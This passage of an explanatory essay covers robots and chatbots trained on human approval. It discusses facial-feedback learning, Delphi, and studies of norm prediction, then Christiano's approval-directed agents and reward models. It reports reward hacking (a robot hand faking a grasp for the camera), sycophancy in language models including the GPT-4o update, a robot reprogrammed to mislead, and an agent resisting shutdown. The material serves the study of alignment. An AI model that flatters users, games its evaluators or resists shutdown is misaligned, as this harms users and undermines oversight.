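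Six of the researchers first tried to interpret the facial reactions themselves. They watched each person's reactions alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Five of the six did better than chance, but only one result was statistically significant. The faces evidently carry some information, but even people who designed the game found it hard to extract.

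Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to infer gains and losses from facial expressions and head movements. The network never received the state of the game, so engineers could also use it for other tasks. They tested it in three ways:

- On recordings that they had kept out of the training, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance.
- Ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. It assigned a probability to each possible ranking of the objects, updated these after each reaction, and drove according to the most probable ranking. With nine of the ten people it earned more than a taxi driving at random, and with seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving.
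- Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans from other objects. Averaged over these viewers, the network's ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking.

A driver that moves at random is easy to beat, and Cui and colleagues call the live test preliminary, but the taxi learned something useful from people who weren't trying to teach it.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, looked at bystanders' faces for signs that a mistake had happened. Thirty people watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a robot failing, ten showed a human failing and ten showed nothing going wrong. Each participant wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the face from below. The researchers analysed data from 25 participants and excluded the other five for technical reasons, including large earrings that shook in front of the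 cameras.

The researchers' best program was 65.8 per cent accurate at detecting whether a person was reacting to a failure when it had not trained on that person's data. A program that always answered "nothing wrong" would have been about 58 per cent accurate, because that share of the video frames showed neutral reactions. Accuracy rose to 84.7 per cent when the program trained on 5 per cent of the same person's data. But the researchers selected that 5 per cent at random, so it probably included reactions to the same videos used in the test, and the program might do worse with a new kind of mistake.

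Parreira and colleagues define an error as an action that doesn't go as intended. By this definition, a burglar makes an error if he trips, but not if he completes the theft as planned. Bystanders would probably react to the theft too, but nobody has trained this program to recognise moral disapproval.

### Why a frown is hard to use

A robot has to work out what a person is reacting to. If Ana's daughter frowns while the robot is serving soup, she may dislike the soup, the way the robot is pouring it, or a message on her phone. TAMER assumes that each piece of feedback refers to a single recent act, and Cui and colleagues kept their observers in a room with little to look at besides the taxi. A reaction can also concern a whole series of movements. The arm that sorted cans sent commands to its joints every 25 milliseconds, but people were probably reacting to the whole attempt to pick up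 an item and put it in the bin. The researchers therefore averaged the network's scores over each attempt. This helps to show whether people liked the attempt, but not what they liked about it.

A robot has to work out which act a person is reacting to. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to give feedback, and in that time the TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. TAMER spreads the credit over recent acts, according to how likely each is to have prompted the feedback. COACH assumes a fixed delay. MacGlashan and colleagues set it at 0.2 seconds, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that just over a second worked for a different task and different trainers. People can also react early, as when they gasp at a glass about to fall.

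These corrections work for delays of about a second. If the robot lies to Ana about her savings on Monday and she finds out on Thursday, her anger comes millions of decisions later, and neither method would trace it to the lie. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future research.

A robot that learns from people's reactions can mistake politeness for approval. A guest who smiles through an overcooked dinner would teach a robot cook to overcook the next one. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. We can learn little about politeness from their experiment, because people had no reason to be polite to a simulated taxi. Politeness matters more when someone depends on the people around her. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, remark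 that people of low status aren't always free to voice moral criticism. They were thinking of robots, but the same is true of Ana, an old woman who needs help getting out of bed. If she smiles at a carer who handles her roughly, a robot that trusts her smile may handle her roughly too.

People don't all react in the same way. Nods and head shakes were among the seven gestures that helped Cui and colleagues read their observers, but many Bulgarians traditionally nod to say no. A network trained only on people who nod to say yes would mistake that refusal for approval. The bystander study suggests that training on each individual helps, and Cui and colleagues hope it will also protect groups missing from the original data. But to teach a network how a person's face looks when something has gone wrong, engineers need examples that they already know went wrong. The score makes this easy in a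 taxi game, but in moral matters someone has to make the moral judgment before training can start.

A robot can't learn from reactions it doesn't observe. If it vacuums a flat at six in the morning, it may see that its owner, an early riser, is delighted, but not that the woman downstairs is lying awake, furious. It could try to predict her reaction, but it would get no feedback to correct the prediction. Even the reactions it observes can be misleading. Cui and colleagues warn that anyone who knows a robot adapts to reactions can fake them to manipulate it, and that this could harm others. For example, an impatient hospital visitor could scowl whenever a robot stopped to let a patient pass, to teach it not to stop.

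Better sensors may make reactions easier to detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used signals decoded from people's brains to train a simulated robot arm, which did about as well as one given detailed rewards written by engineers. Brain signals might reveal disapproval that a polite smile hides. But they would come only from people wearing the equipment, and they wouldn't show whether those people were right to object.

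### A body or a set of norms

A TAMER program has no values apart from its predictions of a person's feedback. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue that a moral robot should have values of its own, based in its body. They would give it a kind of physiology, with simulated hormones and internal quantities that matter to its functioning. Battery charge could be one such quantity. Some things would then be good or bad for the robot, whatever anyone thought of them.

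Balkenius and colleagues would build simple emotions on this basis. They calculate how good or bad an emotional state is by adding hope and relief and subtracting fear and frustration. The robot's reaction to an event depends on how much better or worse the outcome is than the robot expected. Pride is the expectation of social rewards such as praise, and shame is the expectation of social punishment. This account of pride resembles the theory that pride is a forecast of other people's approval.

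In the main example, a robot sees one agent hit another and hears the victim cry out. The robot lowers the value it assigns to hitting, just as if it had hit someone itself and got the same response. It also has to work out who caused the harm and what each agent was trying to do. Then it should reproach the attacker and perhaps stop him. The robot is responding to the victim's pain rather than to an onlooker's disapproval, so it would learn the same lesson if every onlooker cheered. In that respect it is closer to Hume's sympathetic spectator than to a program that maximises approval.

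Balkenius and colleagues outline a proposal rather than report on a working robot, and they acknowledge what could go wrong. The robot might come to value the victim less because she is someone who gets hit. It would struggle to learn why some communities think raising a flag upside down is terrible, because the offence depends on what the flag means to them. They also ask how good the people it would learn from are. They distinguish between doing what we think is right and doing what is right, and they expect the robot to learn only the first.

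What a robot learns from people's reactions depends on which reactions it sees. Ana doesn't protest when her relatives spend her savings, because she doesn't know about it, and her grandson smiles at his new car. A robot that learned from their reactions could conclude that taking an old woman's money makes people happy. The robot's own needs, such as keeping its battery charged, wouldn't correct the mistake, because they needn't make it care about Ana. Balkenius and colleagues say that, to have empathy, a robot must also be able to predict other people's reactions and mirror them in its own emotions.

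Malle and Scheutz begin instead with what people expect of one another. They divide moral competence into five elements:

- a system of norms;
- a moral vocabulary;
- moral judgment, with or without emotion;
- moral decisions and actions;
- moral communication, such as criticising others and explaining oneself.

A robot with these abilities could use much more information than a frown provides. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people judge from this alone that she acted intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, that explains why she would steal one on purpose. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, taking it looks like an accident. A competent robot would change its judgment in the same way. It could also explain its own conduct by justifying what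 it did on purpose and giving the causes of what it did by accident.

Norms and language help with some of the problems of reading faces. A rule against vacuuming before eight protects the woman downstairs even if the robot never meets her. And Ana's daughter can say, "The soup is fine, but you're dripping on the carpet," which she couldn't convey with her face alone.

Balkenius and colleagues put emotions at the centre of morality, but Malle and Scheutz doubt that a robot needs them. They think few people would deny that a robot acted morally if it reduced others' pain through careful reasoning. They add that the robot should still show some concern, because a person could be upset to hear a flat voice assess how much blame someone deserves for hitting a child. Their standard is more practical for engineers, who can check whether a robot reduces pain but not whether it feels pain.

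However, Malle and Scheutz describe what ordinary people expect, and say they aren't defining "true" moral competence. Their robot would update its norms by observing what the locals expect and punish. In the town where nearly everybody thinks servants need beating, it would learn to approve of the beatings. They also say robots should sometimes hold back criticism because people will see robots as low in status, though safety concerns could override this. Since Ana's money is not obviously a matter of safety, a tactful robot might say nothing to her relatives about it.

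### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a robot that helps a person by predicting her choices, and then found out how much they had to change to make it harmful. They used a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two 60-centimetre humanoid robots stood in an arena with two marked positions that served as buttons. One robot played the human and the other played her assistant. Only the assistant knew which button was correct.

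About once a second the assistant went through the following steps:

1. It worked out from the player's direction which button she was heading for.
2. It listed five things it could do: nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
3. It predicted where both of them would end up in each case, assuming that she would go wherever it pointed.
4. It gave each outcome a value, and acted on the best one if the differences were large enough.

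The robot valued each outcome using two scores, one for itself and one for the player, which was also a robot. The further each robot ended up from the wrong button, the higher its score. One line of code determined how the two scores counted towards the outcome's value, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line.

| Value of an outcome | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
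|---|---|---|
| Player's score | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the right button |
| Assistant's own score | Assistant goes there itself and blocks her | Assistant goes to the right button and lets her lose |
| Minus the player's score | Assistant points to the wrong button | Assistant does nothing |

The "human" was a robot that always followed the assistant's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a real person would be fooled. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is hardly surprising. But it shows that predicting what someone will do doesn't determine the robot's aim. The assistant predicted the player's movements in the same way in every row of the table, and it needed those predictions as much to mislead her as to help her.

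Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that it may be unwise to build ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars, because a dishonest manufacturer or a hacker could reverse it. One could object that a car has to predict what pedestrians will do anyway to avoid hitting them, so leaving out the ethical rules wouldn't remove that ability, which is the dangerous one. They answer that explicit rules make an attack easier because they put control of the robot's behaviour in a few places. That is plausible for their assistant, where changing one line was enough to reverse its behaviour. But it seems a better reason to protect the rules than to leave them out, although they doubt that encryption would stop a determined hacker.

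The same is true of approval models. If an engineer made TAMER choose the act with the lowest predicted feedback instead of the highest, the program would do whatever its trainer was likely to dislike most, without any new knowledge of her. A robot that can predict which words will calm Ana can use them to break the news about her savings gently or to stop her asking about the money, and more accurate predictions would make it better at either.

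## If a machine predicts moral verdicts well, does it know what is right?

The robots in the shell game only had to predict where a player would walk. Predicting what people will think of an act is harder, but by 2025 the leading *language models*, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, did it very well. A machine that predicts people's approval accurately might know a good deal about right and wrong, depending on how reliably approval indicates that an act is right. Tests of the machine's predictions can't show how reliable that sign is.

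### Belching on the bus

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting or belching, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. The 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the average rating of each scenario served as the norm.

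The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a model from the company OpenAI, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. They asked five times about each scenario and averaged the answers. To compare the model with the participants, they calculated how far each one's answers were from the norm on average:

error = mean of |answer − average rating|

For example, if the average ratings of three scenarios are 7, 4 and 2, and a participant answers 9, 4 and 1, she is off by 2, 0 and 1, so her average error is 1. GPT-4.5's was 0.68, smaller than every participant's. Unlike the participants, the model could use decimals, but when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, it still beat all but two participants. Three newer models did almost as well.

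| Model | Error | Error, whole numbers | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly better with the averages than GPT-4.5's did, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation compared with 89 per cent. But GPT-5's error was larger. This can happen because a model can put the scenarios in nearly the right order and still rate many of them too high or too low.

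The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad even where it is the considerate way to talk. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude and Gemini also rated reading in church too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. Across all scenarios, correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

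A serious weakness of the comparison with people is that the models estimated the average rating, whereas the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that someone who rates an act as inappropriate is mostly reporting a shared norm, not a personal taste. That is plausible for belching, but a man who loves it when strangers sing on the bus, and knows that most passengers hate it, might honestly answer 8 and get a large error. If the researchers had asked him what other people would say, he might have been almost exactly right. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving people and models the same task.

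The study shows that a model's estimate is closer to average American opinion than nearly any individual American's opinion is, but not that models are better than people at *predicting* opinion. Most of the scenarios also concern manners, where being right may mean little more than being acceptable.

### Strangers and radio guests

An agent that wants to avoid trouble also needs to know what people will do about an act they dislike. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 scenarios about someone breaking a norm, based on situations from the discussion site Reddit. They asked 871 Americans and six language models how observers would feel and act. The observers were family and close friends, more distant acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers.

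The human participants expected strangers to do nothing in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for family and close friends. Yet they attributed anger, contempt or disgust to strangers more often (65 per cent against 47). A machine that learned only from sanctions would therefore wrongly predict that strangers disapprove very little.

The models expected more gossip and confrontation than people did, and their predictions of what observers would do were worst for strangers. When the researchers asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues suspect that the training texts contain more outrage than everyday tolerance, but they didn't test this.

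The study also compared the models with people's expectations, not with what observers really do. People may expect too much punishment, much as the Princeton students overestimated how comfortable their classmates were with drinking. If so, the models are even further from observers' real behaviour than the study suggests. Someone who asked a chatbot how her friends would take a confession might then keep quiet for no good reason.

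In both of these studies, the models judged acts that someone else had described. An agent that acts on approval first has to think of the possible acts. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task with 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of guests, usually three, advises listeners. In one dilemma, a woman's partner, Finn, goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend and mentions her only if asked. The models received each dilemma as if from an ordinary user and responded with open-ended advice. Other programs then split the advice into separate recommendations and compared these with the panel's.

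The researchers averaged two scores, one for how much of the advice the model and the panel had in common and one for how often they agreed about an action that both had discussed. The best model, Mistral Small, averaged 0.568, and GPT-5 averaged 0.521. By the published formulas, even a model that repeated the panel's recommendations exactly would average only about 0.75, so these figures are not percentages of correct answers.

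A low score doesn't show that the advice was bad either. The guests are often celebrities or politicians, they may avoid unpopular opinions on air, and three other guests might have told the woman something else. Mistral Small's advice was also shorter and vaguer than that of a larger model from the same company, which may have made it easier to match. The study tells us more about how much sensible advice can vary than about which model gives the best advice.

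### Delphi

The best-known attempt to build a machine that delivers moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act, and the program answered with a phrase such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which they compiled from existing collections. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated white Americans doing paid piecework online. Delphi could take account of small changes in a description. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations it had not seen before, it matched people's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. (Delphi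 had the advantage of training on the same collection that supplied the test.)

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from Delphi, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Delphi also labelled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful, but spending $15 million okay.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later measured some of these biases. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but roughly 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi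 rejected only 0.2 per cent overall. It had evidently learned something about both how the world treats poor people and how it ought to treat them, and its answers didn't distinguish between the two.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi *descriptive*, meaning that it predicts what a certain group of people would say. They published its training data without endorsing the judgments in it. They trace the approach to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for patterns. They prefer this to programming a machine with principles, partly because principles conflict. For example, praising a husband's awful singing would break a rule against lying, but criticizing it could break a rule against hurting loved ones. They also think researchers impose fewer of their own values when they write no principles.

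Jiang and colleagues concede that a machine trained on people's moral judgments will pick up "systemic, shared prejudices". Rawls came to think that we should use principles of justice to correct people's judgments, as well as using judgments to correct the principles, a method called *reflective equilibrium*. Delphi works only from judgments. Jiang and colleagues later experimented with adding principles, for example by combining Delphi with rules such as "do not kill". That made it somewhat more reliable on questions designed to trip it up, but slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

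### The weight of an ox

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues replied that Delphi couldn't be merely descriptive. A program's answer of "it's wrong" amounts to an instruction not to do the act, unlike a pollster's report that most Americans think an act is wrong, which only describes their opinions. Engineers could easily meet this objection by changing the answer to "most of our raters would call this wrong", but the user would still have to decide whether the raters were right.

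Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to guess an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues consider it a "category error" to treat morality the same way, because an ox has one weight that anybody can check. The average moral judgment tends to reflect the majority's view, and majorities have accepted terrible things. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe today. Many Americans defended slavery in the nineteenth century, and a Delphi trained on the opinions of slaveholders could have predicted their verdicts perfectly.

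Talat and colleagues think ethics develops through debate, as dissenters persuade others to give up views that nearly everyone had accepted. Delphi can't take part in a debate or answer for its verdicts, and the people who supplied its training judgments have no control over how it uses them. Talat and colleagues compare it to "populism without democracy".

Their examples are convincing, but they don't fit easily with the claim about the ox. If the majority was wrong about slavery, there was something to be wrong about, and the majority's opinion might be evidence of it, good or bad. Talat and colleagues could answer that a question can have wrong answers without having exactly one right answer. Even so, the majority's mistakes show only that approval is fallible, which the evidential claim already admits, and not how much weight approval deserves.

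### A hundred and one judges

The *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, states conditions under which a majority vote is good evidence of the right answer. Suppose several judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right whatever anybody thinks. Each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and no judge's mistake makes another's more or less likely. As the number of judges grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one if *p* is above one half, and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

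With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the calculation is short:

- All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.
- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- So the majority is right with probability 0.648.

With 101 judges, at least 51 have to be right, and the probability is the sum of

C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

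for every *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. If *p* is 60 per cent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If *p* is 40 per cent, it is right about 2 per cent of the time. The crowd greatly magnifies whatever small tendency its members have, towards the truth or away from it.

Suppose that a machine predicts the majority's verdict correctly 93 per cent of the time, roughly as Delphi did with its raters, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the majority's. Its own verdicts are then right about 91 per cent of the time with the better judges and about 9 per cent of the time with the worse ones, mostly when it mispredicts the majority. With the worse judges, improving the machine's predictions would therefore make its moral verdicts less accurate.

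Accuracy tests therefore can't answer the moral question. They measure how often the machine agrees with the judges, but the theorem depends on how often the judges are right.

### Shared prejudice

The theorem also requires the judges to err independently. If all 101 of them repeat what they read in the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, then the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

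A shared prejudice is harder to spot than copying. Suppose that each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest, which touch on a prejudice the judges all grew up with. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy will be about 75 per cent instead of 98, and adding more judges with the same upbringing would not help.

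We can't tell from the votes which sort of question the judges are answering, because about 70 of the 101 will typically agree on either sort. In the town where nearly everybody thinks servants need beating, a survey would find as much agreement about beating servants as about feeding orphans, and a machine trained on the answers would predict both verdicts with equal confidence.

Delphi's 1.7 million judgments are therefore much weaker evidence than that many independent opinions. Consulting several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may have learned from many of the same texts. Strimling and colleagues found that models made correlated errors about what Americans think. If the models also share mistakes about what is right, comparing them will not reveal those mistakes.

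Galton could check guesses against the ox's measured weight, but we have no list of correct moral answers against which to measure people's reliability. We can still often tell who is likely to be wrong. Ana's family have a stake in hiding the theft of her savings, and a judge who has never spoken to a servant may know little about how a beating feels. We can't survey an ideal observer, who would have none of these faults, but it makes sense to give such people's opinions less weight and to look for agreement among people whose interests and upbringing differ.

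The evidential claim holds in a limited form, since widespread approval is good evidence on questions where people know the facts, have nothing to gain and form their views separately. A machine that predicts such approval could be a useful adviser, as the social worker was to Paul. But a machine that gives the raters' verdict on every question, whether or not they are reliable about it, hardly knows what is right even when its verdict is correct, because it would also repeat their prejudices.

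### When a machine is the one acting

Most of the judgments in these collections are about what people do. Using them to decide how a robot should act assumes that people judge robots and humans by the same standards.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a story about a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. The agent can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that the agent was a repairman, a repair robot or a stationary AI, and that it either diverted the train or did not. They then rated how much blame the agent deserved. Some who read about the robot saw a drawing of a mechanical-looking machine, and others saw one that looked like a human.

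In the third experiment the agent could save the four miners by dropping a heavy cart onto the track instead. The table gives average blame ratings from the first and third experiments, for participants who read a neutral description and saw a picture.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
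| Third | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human more for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, but they blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for letting the four die than for sacrificing the one. They judged the human-looking robot much as they judged the human, although its story was worded identically to the mechanical robot's.

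The evidence is fragile. In the third experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot just missed statistical significance when participants saw pictures. In the second, with 941 participants, people also blamed the mechanical robot more for acting. In the first, the difference disappeared when the description drew attention to the single miner, and about a third of participants refused to treat the machines as fit to be blamed. None of the three experiments found a reliable difference in whether people called the decision morally wrong. Malle and Scheutz may have found a difference in how people blame agents, even though those people judged the act in much the same way.

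Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found a clearer difference in a less dramatic case. Someone has £10 to share with a stranger, and either divides it personally or lets a language model decide. The researchers asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate each of the 11 possible divisions was, from giving nothing to giving all £10. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common answer, so they had a reason to predict other people's opinions and not just state their own.

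People considered an equal split the most appropriate whether a person or a model made the decision. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions lower when a model had made them. These included the equal split, which they rated about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that gave away what people thought best would therefore still get less approval than a person who did the same. Perhaps participants disliked the owner leaving such a decision to a machine, whatever it decided.

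In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, the stranger could reject the offer, and then neither side got anything. People found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to. When a model made the offer, they found it more acceptable than usual to reject a generous one. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it represents.

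An approval model trained on judgments about people would miss these differences. An engineer could correct that by collecting judgments about machines, but would still have to ask whether the differences matter morally. Some may. A model that gives away money is spending someone else's, so it has reason to be more careful than a person giving away her own. It is much harder to see why a robot's duty to four trapped miners should depend on whether someone drew it with a human face.

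## What goes wrong when a machine is trained to be approved of?

Delphi only had to predict what people would say about an act. Engineers can also use such predictions to train a machine to do whatever people would rate highest. Errors in the predictions then matter more, because a machine searching for high ratings tends to find acts that people rate too highly. Even so, there is a serious argument that such a machine would be safer than one that pursues a goal.

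### Arthur and Hugh

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in the mid-2010s in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagined a machine called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Like the robot in Ana's house, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, but the rating is the one Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur predicts these ratings, so Hugh seldom has to give one himself and need not be present.

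A goal-directed machine looks for acts that will bring about a given result. If the result is winning at chess, it will play a winning move even if Hugh would call it a blunder. Arthur would pass over that move, so his play is limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and far more time than the real one. He can also rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and a machine that takes billions of sensible small steps may play much better than Hugh. Arthur could eventually help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

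The main attraction is that mistakes should be easier to notice and correct. If engineers give a clever machine a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the problem, because people who noticed would change the goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates acts carelessly, Arthur merely does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* considers a machine that receives an order to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by carrying on. Arthur would shut down if Hugh would approve, whatever Arthur believed about its own usefulness.

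Christiano also thought that Hugh wouldn't have to be exceptionally wise. Hugh might have to work out what kind of society people ought to want if he were judging a whole future, but he needs to know only what Arthur knows to judge an act. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh can approve of opening the box more likely to hold it without knowing where the diamond is.

Hugh has to be careful how he rates acts. Suppose a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and Arthur thinks that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best act 1 and every other act 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano advised penalising needless caution only slightly. If Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 0.995. Driving across still has 0.99, so Arthur takes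 the detour.

Christiano raised some of the main objections himself. To make good predictions, Arthur may need goals of its own, such as finding out more about Hugh, and those goals could go wrong in the usual ways. Christiano suggested letting Hugh's approval govern Arthur's internal steps as well, but Hugh can judge only the steps he understands.

A more troubling objection is that engineers who train Arthur on real ratings have to show Hugh some of its proposals, and the highest-scoring ones might be those that distort his judgment as he reads them. Christiano noted that some researchers thought this ruled the approach out. The real Hugh also has perhaps a week to think, whereas the imaginary Hugh's approval was worth having because he reflected for a long time.

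### From ratings to a chatbot

The people who rate chatbots usually spend much less than a week on an answer. Developers commonly use their ratings in four steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Engineers train a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores.
3. The chatbot writes answers to new questions, and the reward model scores them.
4. The engineers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

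In the second step, engineers usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A is ahead by 1 and about 95 per cent if A is ahead by 3. The scores therefore summarise which answers people choose, but the formula that turns them into probabilities has no term for people's reasons.

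Unlike Arthur, a chatbot trained this way acts from habit, as a robot trained with COACH does, and need not predict anybody's approval. Its habits reflect quick judgments by actual people, whereas Arthur's choices depend on what Hugh would think after long consideration.

### The best-looking answer

Suppose each answer has a true value, and its rating is that value plus an error caused by appearances, such as a confident tone. Values and errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, is 1 for the values and *s* for the errors. A machine writes 100 answers and picks the one with the highest rating.

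The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²). The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so that is how far the winner's rating stands out. On average, only a fraction 1 / (1 + *s*²) of the winner's rating is true value. Multiplying these together gives:

expected true value of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + *s*²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected true value |
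|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Nine-tenths of the rating of the last-row machine's winning answer comes from appearance, but someone who saw only the ratings would think that machine was by far the best.

The winner in the last row is still better than an average answer, so this machine is disappointing but harmless. It becomes harmful if people give high ratings to answers that hurt them. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is flattery that gets top marks but leaves the user worse off. A machine that chooses among five answers has about a 5 per cent chance of finding such flattery, which rises to 63 per cent with 100 answers and is almost certain with 1,000. Choosing from more answers therefore makes the machine more likely to harm the user. This is how a reward model can seem reliable on ordinary answers but fail once engineers start training a chatbot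 to score well on it.

### A hand in front of a ball

An early example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots by having people compare short video clips. They wanted a robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

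Nobody had programmed the hand to deceive, but people rated what they could see, and from their viewpoint a hand in front of a ball looked like success. The hand's reward depended on what an onlooker could see, unlike the Approval Reward that Byrnes attributes to people.

Language models soon showed a similar fault, *sycophancy*, which means telling or giving people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In the early 2020s, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger models tended to repeat users' views back to them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found it in five chatbots, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Better lines on the screen would not have helped much with this problem, because the robot hand's evaluators wanted to know where the ball was, whereas someone who enjoys hearing that she is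 right may not be looking for the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and three days later began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The company published no experiment that separated these causes, so the clicks are a likely but unproven cause. In its first statement,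 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, which was also part of what OpenAI had trained the model on.

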